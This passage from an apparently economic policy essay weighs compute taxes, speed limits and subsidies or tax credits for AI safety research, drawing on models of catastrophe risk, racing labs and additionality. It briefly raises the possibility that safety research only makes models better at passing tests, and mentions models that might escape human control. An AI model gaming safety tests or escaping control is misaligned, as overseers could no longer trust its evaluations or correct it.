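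A better reason to phase in the tax is to wait for other countries to adopt it. Suppose half of the research that a tax drives out of one country reappears in another. Each unit of compute removed at home then prevents half as much harm, and the best tax falls from 0.16 to 0.08. This suggests raising the rate as other countries adopt the tax, which may not follow a schedule set in advance.

The growing danger is harder to turn into a tax schedule because the ideal tax rises with capability but falls as safety knowledge accumulates. For the hypothetical lab that bears a twentieth of the harm, four times as much safety research cuts the ideal rate to a quarter of what it was.

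### Does the right rate rise or fall?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage will be. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Firms adopt the new technology too early because they count only part of the damage.

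The ideal tax makes up the difference. In simplified notation, let $m$ be the current probability that the technology is harmful, $a$ the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes its disaster, and $\eta$ the chance that an industry is stuck with it afterwards. The technology has quality $Q$, which grows at rate $g$, and $H$ is the yearly harm to outsiders per unit of quality. With a discount rate of $\rho$, the tax on an industry that uses the technology is

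$$\tau=\frac{m\,a\,\eta\,H\,Q}{\rho-g},$$

and it grows at the rate

$$g-a(1-m).$$

Better technology raises the ideal tax by $g$ a year, while reassurance lowers it by $a(1-m)$. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, $m$ starts at 20 percent, and a harmful technology's effects take 20 years on average to appear, so $a$ is 5 percent. Reassurance therefore lowers the tax by 4 percent a year at first. Since $g$ is 2.6 percent in one case and 3.8 percent in the other, both below 4 percent, the ideal tax falls from the first day in both.

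The tax also starts high. If the harm to outsiders equals the industry's output, the formula gives an initial tax of 36 percent of output with slower growth and 250 percent with faster growth. In the slower-growth case, the tax falls to 15 percent of output after 20 years and 6 percent after 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman's best-known conclusion is that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. For these numbers, their formula implies a tax that starts high and then falls, rather than one that is phased in. The high tax holds most industries back at the start, and more of them adopt as it becomes less of a burden.

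A rising tax makes sense when learning is slow compared with progress. If it took 50 years on average to discover that a technology was harmful, the ideal tax would rise at first by 1 percent a year in the slower case and 2.2 percent in the faster one. AI capability could also grow far faster than a few percent a year for a short time, and the danger might then grow faster than society's understanding of it.

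The model is a limited guide to compute taxes because it assumes that AI quality improves at the same rate whatever firms do, so the tax controls who uses AI but has no effect on capability research. A uniform tax also cannot change the order in which industries adopt AI. If social media companies profit from AI that spreads false information, they will adopt it early at any common rate. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most harmful industries until the risk looks low enough, and they find that combining this with a tax works better than either policy alone.

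### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI's harms simply by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what changes if society learns about them only by using AI. (Gans and Gan are different economists.) His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

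Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes damage of 4 if it is harmful. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm, $m$, is below 25 percent. Now suppose that full adoption would reveal any harm and that society could then withdraw the technology. Adoption is worth $1-4m$ in the first period. If the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, it adds $0.9(1-m)$, because society continues only if AI is harmless. The total is positive as long as $m$ is below 39 percent, so the chance to learn justifies adoption when $m$ is between 25 and 39 percent.

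If society can't reverse adoption, learning makes partial adoption the best first step for both optimists and pessimists. With the same numbers, it is best to start by adopting in 69 percent of the economy instead of all of it if the probability of harm is 20 percent, and in 42 percent instead of none if the probability is 28 percent.

When laboratory tests can reveal the harm, nobody needs to adopt AI early to discover it. Gans calls learning from such tests "lab learning", and in his model it never speeds up adoption. He thinks tests are least reliable where AI interacts with human behaviour, as with a social media algorithm whose wider effects appear only after release.

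For a compute tax, this is mainly an argument for exempting customer compute. A flat tax would discourage both the research that creates stronger models and the use that society learns from. But learning from use helps only with harms that society can survive and correct, such as the job losses, false information and cyberattacks Gans has in mind. The argument is no reason to hurry towards a system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

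### A short danger period

In Gan's scenario, the dangerous stage lasts 18 months at full speed. If a tax started when that stage began and rose steadily to its full rate over five years, it would reach 30 percent of that rate by the end of the stage. Compute doubles every six months, so labs use most of it near the end of the stage, when the tax is highest. Even so, the average unit of compute would face only a fifth of the full rate.

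A slow schedule therefore requires the government to start years before the dangerous stage, when the evidence for acting is weakest. A low initial rate also gives labs little reason to change course early, even though Gan finds that safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage.

Bostrom (2026) takes a different view of when to slow down in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks how long people alive today should want to delay AI far more capable than humans, if it might kill everyone but might also raise their average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. With no safety progress, he recommends launching at once unless the risk is extremely high, because waiting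 would gain nothing.

These delays are short partly because Bostrom leaves out future generations and assumes an enormous benefit for people alive today. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. To follow that pattern, a compute tax would have to stay low for years and then jump, which would give labs a strong reason to finish their work before the jump.

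### When going slower raises the risk

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, society forgoes the technology's benefits while it waits, but waiting adds no danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that some technology is already dangerous. Faster progress then shortens the time society spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes society richer sooner, and a richer society will give up more for safety. In their December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

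The argument depends on where the risk comes from. Some risk accumulates with time, because a dangerous model can cause a disaster in any month it exists. Other risk comes from the experiments needed to reach the next level. *Strategy* (2026), 2PM's commentary on the paper, explains that bringing the same experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, unless doing them faster makes each one more dangerous.

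The next table uses invented numbers to show both kinds of risk. Technology has to pass through ten levels. Each year carries a 1 percent risk whatever the pace. Experiments add 0.25 percentage points a year when technology advances one level a year, and this added risk grows with the square of the pace. The totals are the sums of the yearly risks.

| Levels per year | Years needed | Risk from time | Risk from experiments | Total |
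|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

A tax that slowed progress from four levels a year to two would reduce the total risk, but slowing it further to one level a year would cancel the whole reduction. If the yearly risk from experiments grew only in proportion to the pace, experiments would add 2.5 percent at any pace, and the fastest pace would be the safest.

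Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version considers an acceleration of all technology equally, including technology that reduces risk. A flat compute tax does nearly the reverse, slowing safety research along with everything else. The result changes if safety research can continue at its own pace. Suppose safety work lowers both kinds of risk in the table by 20 percent a year, however fast capability advances. Total risk is then 5 percent at one level a year, 6 percent at two and 9.6 percent at four, so the slowest pace is now the safest. The argument against slowing down is therefore much stronger against a flat tax than against one that exempts safety compute.

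### A limit on speed instead of a rising price

A tax schedule fixed years ahead can't adjust to new information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that knows less than the firm developing a technology. The firm learns both as it scales up the technology and as time passes. It cannot undo what it has built, and it cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success.

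One recommendation is to cap how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop scaling up if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays no tax below the cap. Because the firm is eager to scale up, it has probably seen bad news if it chooses to stay below the cap, and society would want it to slow down too.

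A tax gives no such guarantee. For example, a lab might gain 1 from each further step if the technology is safe and lose 1 if it is dangerous, while society gains 1 or loses 10. With a tax of 0.2 per step, the lab continues whenever it is more than 60 percent sure that the technology is safe, but society would want it to be 91 percent sure. If the possible harm to society doubles at every step, a lab that remains 65 percent sure will keep going while society's expected loss grows without limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In the worst case, a constant tax on each unit of research can leave society worse off by any amount unless a hard limit stops the developer, because the absence of accidents makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue.

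The speed limit also avoids a credibility problem. A government that announces a tax schedule may later want to change it, and labs that expect the change will not prepare for the tax. In the 2026 paper, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend this result to cases where waiting also gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger.

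I would give this argument less weight in a race, because the model has a single firm and no foreign rivals. The regulator also has to measure how far the technology has advanced, and if it did so by compute, better algorithms would weaken the cap as they do a compute tax. The worst-case standard is also demanding, and a government with a reasonable idea of what labs are likely to learn might do well enough with a tax.

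### Buying before the tax arrives

An announced tax affects behaviour before anyone pays it. For example, owners of oil and coal may sell more now if they expect higher carbon taxes later, a possibility the economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the green paradox in 2008. With a compute tax, it is the buyers who would hurry, purchasing more before the tax takes effect.

Falling prices work against this. Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 today, its price falls by a share $f$ each year, and the interest rate is $\rho$. If a purchase tax of $\tau$ starts in a year, buying now instead of then costs an extra

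$$1-\frac{(1-f)(1+\tau)}{1+\rho}.$$

With $f$ at 30 percent, $\rho$ at 10 percent and no tax, the extra cost of buying now is 0.36, so a lab buys now only if a year's use of the chips is worth at least that much to it. An announced tax of 20 percent cuts the extra cost to 0.24, so labs also buy early when a year's use is worth between 0.24 and 0.36. If the tax is above 57 percent, waiting costs more than buying now, and a lab would gain by buying chips it needs next year even if it stored them unused until then.

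The 57 percent threshold understates how likely stockpiling is, because it is for a lab that buys a whole year early, and a lab can wait until the last day before the tax. At these rates, holding an idle chip costs about 3.8 percent a month in lost price cuts and interest. If a 20 percent tax took effect all at once, labs would therefore save money by buying early any chips they had planned to buy in the first 4.8 months, and the tax would raise very little in that time. If the government reached 20 percent in six equal monthly steps, no lab would gain by buying chips more than a month before it needed them.

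Chip supply also limits the rush to buy chips before the tax begins. If factories are already at full capacity, early orders mostly raise chip prices, so the chipmaker gains and total compute grows little. But the richest labs can outbid the others and might enter the taxed period with a larger share of the world's chips.

### Taxing purchases or use

A tax on use removes the reason to stockpile chips before it begins, because an hour of processing time is taxed the same no matter when the lab bought the chip. An announced tax on use may even reduce early purchases, because it makes every chip less valuable. Labs could still rush to finish some training runs before the tax begins, but they can't store chip time, so a lab whose chips are already busy has little spare capacity for this.

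A purchase tax is easier to collect than a tax on use, because a few companies sell most AI chips and each sale happens once. A tax on use requires records from every data centre, including those where labs run their own chips. The essay Keep the Future Human describes chips that could record their own use. Like a prepaid electricity meter, a built-in governor would allow a set amount of training or serving customers, measured in time or operations, and then stop the chip until the user obtained new permission. A government using this method would have to wait for the new chips to replace existing ones.

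A simpler compromise is a yearly charge on every AI chip a company owns. It would cover stockpiled chips and require only a register of owners. Companies would pay as much for idle chips as for those in use, but chips this expensive rarely sit idle for long unless a tax gives companies a reason to hoard them.

### A percentage or a fixed charge per operation

A government can tax compute as a percentage of its price or charge a fixed amount for each operation. If both taxes start at the same level, the percentage tax soon collects less per operation than the fixed charge as compute gets cheaper. The table assumes that the price falls by 30 percent a year and that both taxes start at 0.10.

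| Year | Price of a unit of compute | Fixed charge of 0.10, as a share of the price | Charge per unit under a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 14% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 29% | 0.03 |

The fixed charge on each operation becomes a larger share of the price of compute as chips get cheaper, so the tax phases in without the government ever having to vote for an increase. This is the right pattern if an operation does the same expected harm every year, because the ideal tax depends on the harm and not on the price of chips. A constant percentage tax would charge about a third as much for the same operation after three years.

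The charge per operation has to rise as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, the government has to double the charge each year to keep the tax on that capability constant. The charge would equal 29 percent of the price after one year, 82 percent after two and 233 percent after three. By the third year, the increase would be steep enough for labs to gain by buying chips a year early and leaving them idle, unless the government taxed the use of chips rather than their purchase.

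Each method has a loophole. A percentage tax needs a sale price, but Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, and a seller could move part of a chip's price into a software contract. A charge per operation would have to specify how much each kind of operation counts, because Nvidia's H100 chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones.

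### Existing charges on AI chips

The United States already collects money on some AI chips, but for reasons of trade and national security. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The following month he imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips for American data centres.

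These charges depend on where a chip is going, so an American lab that trains its models in the United States pays little of them. They may make its compute slightly cheaper, because a charge on exports leaves more chips for domestic buyers.

The United States has also announced a chip tariff well in advance. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative set a new tariff on Chinese semiconductors at zero, with an increase due in June 2027. The tariff depends on where a chip was made, and the investigation behind it concerned older kinds of chip, such as those in cars and household appliances. The government did not say what the later rate would be, so buyers who knew when to stockpile could not tell how much to buy.

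## What does a subsidy for safety research buy?

Announcing a subsidy for safety research in advance gives labs a reason to delay that research until the subsidy starts, whereas buyers who expect a chip tax hurry to buy before it begins. So there is little reason to phase a subsidy in slowly, but the government still has to decide how much more safety research is worth paying for.

### How much safety spending could be worth

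Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower a one-time risk of extinction, if people care only about their own lives and not about future generations. The best share, $z$, satisfies

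$$\frac{z}{1-z}=\eta\times\delta\times v.$$

The first factor, $\eta$, is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second, $\delta$, is the risk itself. The third, $v$, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, and the average American consumes about 56,000 dollars a year, so $v$ is about 180. For the other two factors, Jones takes 0.01 and 1 percent, which he considers cautious. The product is

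$$0.01\times1\%\times180=1.8\%,$$

so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

Optimal spending is much higher in his full model because it assumes that spending works better. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years. Spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending can remove more than half. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

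The best amount to spend on safety research depends heavily on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs. The baseline result of 15.8 percent is also sensitive to effectiveness. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline case yields about three dollars of benefit. If safety research were a fifth as effective, that dollar would yield only 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

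These percentages cover everything a society spends on lowering the risk, including what labs would spend without help, so they are not subsidy rates. A high subsidy rate can go with little total spending. For the lab that bears a twentieth of the harm, the government pays 95 percent of the price of safety compute, but the first best needs only 4 units of it. Jones doesn't ask who should do the spending, or whether there are enough researchers to use the money well.

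### What governments spend now

One percent of American GDP is about 300 billion dollars a year. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least 55 million dollars for AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. Up to 10 million of that was for the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of more than 55 million dollars every two days on training, research and its own use of its models.

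Britain has a fund specifically for alignment, which is research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The government's AI Security Institute launched this fund, the Alignment Project, with 15 million pounds in July 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 it had grown to 27 million pounds and was supporting about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed 5.6 million pounds of this, and other companies and charities also gave support, so public money makes up only part of the total.

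These sums leave out some publicly funded work, such as research by the AI Security Institute's own staff, but they are still small compared with public support for AI in general. Britain's national research funder has committed 1.6 billion pounds to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

If Jones is even roughly right, governments could increase safety funding many times over before reaching the optimal amount. But a field that receives tens of millions of dollars cannot absorb hundreds of billions in a year, so for now it is more useful to ask what the next dollar would buy and in what form governments should provide it.

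### Grants, free compute and prizes

A grant lets the government choose the work. The Alignment Project pays up to 1 million pounds per project. A university group with no other source of money probably would not have done the research without the grant, so a grant is more likely to lead to new research. But outside researchers often can't study models that labs have not released, and the government needs staff who can judge proposals.

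Free compute limits what recipients can do with the support. The Alignment Project includes 5 million pounds of credits for Amazon's cloud, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Recipients cannot spend the credits on salaries, and a funder can require the work to run on machines it can inspect. However, free compute does little for research that is short of people or ideas rather than chips.

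A prize rewards results, so the government doesn't have to check what anyone spent. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard of labs that solve recognised safety problems. He argues that companies can fake a tax claim more easily than the respect of other researchers. But he reports that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a leaderboard based on those tests could reward the lab with the strongest model.

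Prizes would work better for problems with a clear test. For example, a referee could plant hidden faults in a set of models and pay the teams that found the most. Nobody can yet write a clear test of whether a system more capable than its makers would stay under control.

### Tax credits

A tax credit leaves the choice of research to the labs, which know their own systems best and have access to their newest models. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let developers subtract 25 percent of their qualifying safety spending from their tax bills. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings unless they were too sensitive, and maintain a published policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years.

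In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, as Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported. The law Congress passed in July instead helped research of every kind. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the law lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately rather than over five years. They can also claim a long-standing research credit of up to 20 percent of their spending above a base amount.

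That older credit can cover rented computing power, and OpenAI wants it to cover more. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports extending it to computing capacity that a company reserves for itself in someone else's data centre. The extension would make capability research cheaper along with safety research, which is roughly the opposite of what a compute tax would do.

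A 25 percent safety credit would be well below the ideal rate for the lab that bears a twentieth of the harm. The lab would stop buying safety compute when the last dollar prevented 15 dollars of harm, compared with 20 dollars without the credit. The table shows how different rates would affect the lab, which starts with 1 unit of safety compute.

| Share of the price the government pays | Safety compute | Chance of disaster | Cost to the government |
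|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 4.3% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3.6% | 0.7 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.1% | 4.4 |

The 25 percent credit is still a bargain in this example. It costs the government 0.3 and reduces expected harm to other people by 2.5. But most of the possible reduction in risk requires much higher credit rates than anyone has proposed.

*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, combines a research credit with two other measures. Buyers of secure AI products would get a tax benefit, and the government would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. An earlier draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included tax penalties that would rise if developers failed to comply. The penalties and the loss of tax benefits bring the plan closer to a two-part instrument, because a developer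 that can't show its systems are safe would pay more than one that can.

The benefit for buyers is the weakest part of the proposal. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent tax credit on each token, the fragment of text that labs usually bill for. Foreign labs would have a reason to meet American safety standards so that their customers could claim it, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. But the credit would also increase sales of AI, and labs could spend the extra revenue on capability research. Unless the safety standard was hard to meet, the credit would mostly subsidise AI use.

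Arbel models the research credit on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the Act's credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks rich AI labs would respond the same way. He points to OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, delivered only 1 to 2 percent. The comparison supports using a credit to redirect spending, but a tax authority can check how many patients have a disease much more easily than whether a research project is about safety.

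### Work that labs would have done anyway

Additionality is the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy. Evidence on tax credits for research in general is fairly encouraging. Hall and Van Reenen (2000) reviewed earlier studies in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads companies to spend about one more dollar on research. The lab in the table responds less strongly. At a subsidy rate of 25 percent, each dollar from the government adds about 55 cents of safety compute, because most of the money pays for the unit the lab would have bought anyway.

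The rule that spending must exceed last year's is meant to address this problem. But if the credit then applies to all of a lab's safety spending, a lab that goes from $100 million to $101 million receives $25.25 million for adding $1 million of research.

If the credit covers only the increase in spending over the previous year, the government wastes much less, but the lab has almost no reason to spend more. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents of credit. It also raises the baseline for next year by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents if the lab's spending is still growing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the net credit is worth only 2.3 cents to the lab today.

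A fixed starting point, such as each lab's spending in 2025, would solve this because spending more now would not reduce later credits. But AI companies are growing so fast that a fixed starting point would soon exclude very little of their spending from the credit. A lab that quadrupled its compute in a year and halved the share it gave to safety would still double its safety research, so it would qualify under either rule. Requiring labs to give safety a rising share of their research compute would be better.

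A subsidy can also replace safety work that somebody else would have paid for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra training that makes the system less likely to give bad advice. Accidents cost the agencies money, and the supplier benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge them.

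Each agency tops up the supplier's training until its system has had a target amount of safety training,

$$k=\left(\frac{\beta\,b\,A}{\ell}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}.$$

Here $b$ measures how much accidents cost an agency when its system has had little safety training, and $\ell$ is the price of one more training example. $A$ measures how much an agency's profit depends on its costs, and $\beta$ how quickly extra examples reduce accidents. The supplier's own spending doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't change an agency's target. If the target is 100 and the supplier's training is worth 40, each agency adds 60. If a subsidy raised the supplier's 40 to 60, each agency would add only 40, and the system would be no safer than before.

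In that case the government should subsidise the agencies. If $\beta$ is 0.5, paying a quarter of their training costs raises the target from 100 to 121. A fine that increased the cost of accidents by a third would have the same effect, because the formula depends on $b$ divided by $\ell$. Tsoy notes that fines need no public money but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies have the opposite advantages. An audit that enforces a minimum standard doesn't reduce total safety training, but a very strict standard might drive the supplier out of the market.

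When the agencies do no safety training themselves, a subsidy for the supplier does make the system safer. This is probably the relevant case for large-scale dangers. A travel agency can do little about a model that might escape human control, so the subsidy would replace little of the agency's work. But this extends Tsoy's argument beyond his model, which excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more training reliably reduces. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

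### Relabelled work and higher pay

Some of the extra research companies report is not real. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a policy that cut a company's tax rate if its research spending passed a set share of its sales. Many companies moved just past the threshold, partly by calling administrative costs research. This relabelling accounted for 24 percent of the research companies reported.

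AI labs might relabel less than this, because the Chinese companies gained a large tax cut by just crossing a threshold. They might also relabel more, because an auditor can tell an office bill from a laboratory bill, but the same experiment can be both capability and safety research. The American proposal covers eight areas of work, including data privacy, protection against attacks, and research on how people and AI work together. Labs already do much of this work to improve their products.

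Arbel takes the problem seriously but thinks labs would have little reason to cheat. He argues that they already have all the money they want for capability research, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But the simplest way for a lab to cheat is to describe work it was already doing as safety research and collect the credit, which doesn't require diverting any money. The Chinese case involved this kind of relabelling.

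Relabelling also does more damage in AI safety than it did in China, where it only wasted public money. In AI, it makes capability research cheaper. China's threshold may have been a sensible choice, because Chen and his co-authors found it worked better than an ordinary credit when relabelling was common.

Even money that reaches real research can raise pay instead of funding more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists cannot rise quickly. When the American government spent more on research, scientists' pay went up, especially in fields close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

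These findings together suggest roughly what a subsidised dollar buys. Suppose each dollar of subsidy leads labs to report one more dollar of safety research, as Hall and Van Reenen's review suggests. If 24 percent of that is relabelled work, 76 cents of real spending remain. If the usual estimate of added research is also 30 to 50 percent too high because some of the spending goes to higher pay, the dollar buys 51 to 58 cents' worth of additional research. The figures come from different countries and industries, so they show only that losing about half the money would not be unusual.

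Higher pay for researchers is less of a loss in AI than in most fields. Goolsbee worried that government projects would draw scientists away from private research. But if better-paid safety jobs attract people from capability research, they reduce risk both by adding to safety research and by slowing capability research. Labs also spend heavily on chips, not just salaries. The greater difficulty is that people who train stronger models cannot always become good safety researchers in a few months. Grants for students and early-career researchers would increase the number of qualified people, but only after several years.

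### When safety research helps labs go faster

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which lowers the optimal subsidy, but nobody has measured how large this effect is in practice. The publication rule in the American proposal could increase the effect. Rivals would learn from each safety result without repeating the research, but they would also learn anything in it that improved their products.

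Labs may respond to safer systems by taking more risks, just as drivers with better brakes may go faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and Gan estimates its size in a model of three racing labs, where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept 50 percent of their compute in capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the labs raise that share to 61 percent because going faster is now less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction.

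That calculation assumes the labs judge the improvement correctly. If safety research only made models better at passing tests, labs would still speed up but would gain no protection, and the risk would end up above 75 percent. The same could happen after release if a lab gave a model more freedom to act on its own because the model seemed safe. Research that shows a system's true danger does not have this drawback, which is a reason to subsidise testing by people outside the labs.

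Gan also calculates what happens if every lab has to raise the share of its compute that it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Although this is a requirement rather than a subsidy, it shows what a very successful subsidy might achieve. The lab in the earlier table would need a subsidy of about 96 percent to increase its safety compute fivefold. The next table compares the requirement with a common rule under which the labs jointly choose a slower pace.

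| Safety share of compute | Pace of capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Labs race | 75.0% |
| 25% | Labs stay at 50% of compute | 46% |
| 25% | Labs race | 53.6% |
| 5% | Labs jointly slow down, by at most 12 months | 47% |
| 5% | Labs jointly slow down, with no limit | 5.8% |
| 25% | Labs jointly slow down, with no limit | 4.1% |

The 46 percent comes from putting the higher safety share into Gan's equations while holding capability research at 50 percent of compute. When the labs are free to respond, they raise capability research to 75 percent, all the compute that safety research leaves, which cancels about a quarter of the gain. Most of the remaining gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent comes from time.

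Gan assumes that dedicated compute speeds up only half of safety learning, and with square-root returns, so five times as much dedicated compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Slowing down without limit at the ordinary safety share lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which gives the labs almost four times as long to learn.

If learning rose in proportion to the safety share, the same equations would put the risk at about 4 percent even with labs racing at 75 percent of their compute. That is no higher than the risk under the joint slowdown with Gan's own assumption. Whether a safety subsidy can replace a slowdown therefore depends largely on how much faster safety research goes when it gets more compute, which Gan assumes rather than estimates.

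The joint slowdown also appears to have few drawbacks because the model leaves most of them out. The labs care only about what they own at the end of the race, discounted at 3 percent a year, and lose nothing when customers have to wait for better models. They therefore agree to cut capability research to less than 0.1 percent of their compute. If they are allowed to delay by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47 percent, not much below the 53.6 percent that the safety requirement achieves without any agreement on speed.

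These results all depend on scenario judgments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month period in a worked example, and Gan chose many of the other inputs himself. When he instead assumes that racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, an unlimited joint slowdown cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, so either policy can gain much less.

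Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits of safety but accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. He concludes that the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race. A safety subsidy would not slow it either, because each lab would still have as much to gain from getting ahead.

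### New firms

A subsidy makes an industry more profitable, which may attract new companies. The effect on risk depends on what those companies do. The Alignment Project offers venture capital to firms that want to sell alignment tools, according to Transformer. Such firms add safety research without competing to build stronger models, although their tools may help the labs that buy them build those models faster.

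In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs racing at the frontier, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Going from three labs to four adds six percentage points, about twice the reduction in risk that labs undo by speeding up when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive.

An ordinary research credit is unlikely to bring in a fourth lab. If safety takes 4 percent of a lab's compute, a 25 percent credit lowers its total compute bill by only 1 percent. A 10 percent credit for buyers could matter much more, because it applies to everything a certified company sells. Helping existing labs selectively would avoid rewarding newcomers, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows that it can make the race more dangerous.

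## What does each instrument cost, and who bears it?

A safety subsidy moves money from taxpayers to AI labs, while a compute tax moves money from labs and their customers to the government. Either way, the transfer is much larger than the gain to society. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which labs start with 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers.

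| Policy | Labs and their customers | Government budget | Safety of everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.16 on all compute | −14.72 | +13.44 | +2.56 | +1.28 |
| Subsidy of 0.80 on all safety compute | +5.60 | −7.20 | +3.20 | +1.60 |

The labs gain more from the subsidy than the people it protects do. Of the 7.20 that the government spends, 4.00 pays for the 5 units of safety compute that the labs would have bought anyway. The totals also treat a dollar as equally valuable in every column, which is wrong if society loses something when the government raises money.

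### The cost of public funds

A higher income tax makes some people work less, retire earlier or take their pay in untaxed forms. Society loses the value of that work on top of the money the government collects. The cost of public funds adds the two together for each dollar raised. If it is 1.30, each dollar raised costs society that dollar plus another 30 cents.

At that cost, the subsidy of 0.80 does more harm than good. Raising 7.20 costs an extra 2.16, which turns the gain of 1.60 into a loss of 0.56. Write $k$ for the extra cost of each public dollar, here 0.30. With the demand in the worked example, the best subsidy on all safety compute falls from $e_s$, which is 0.80, to

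$$\sigma^{*}=\frac{e_s-k}{1+2k}=0.31,$$

and it gains only 0.39. The $k$ in the numerator comes from paying for the 5 units that the labs already buy. If the government pays only for safety compute above the starting level, that term disappears, and the best rate becomes

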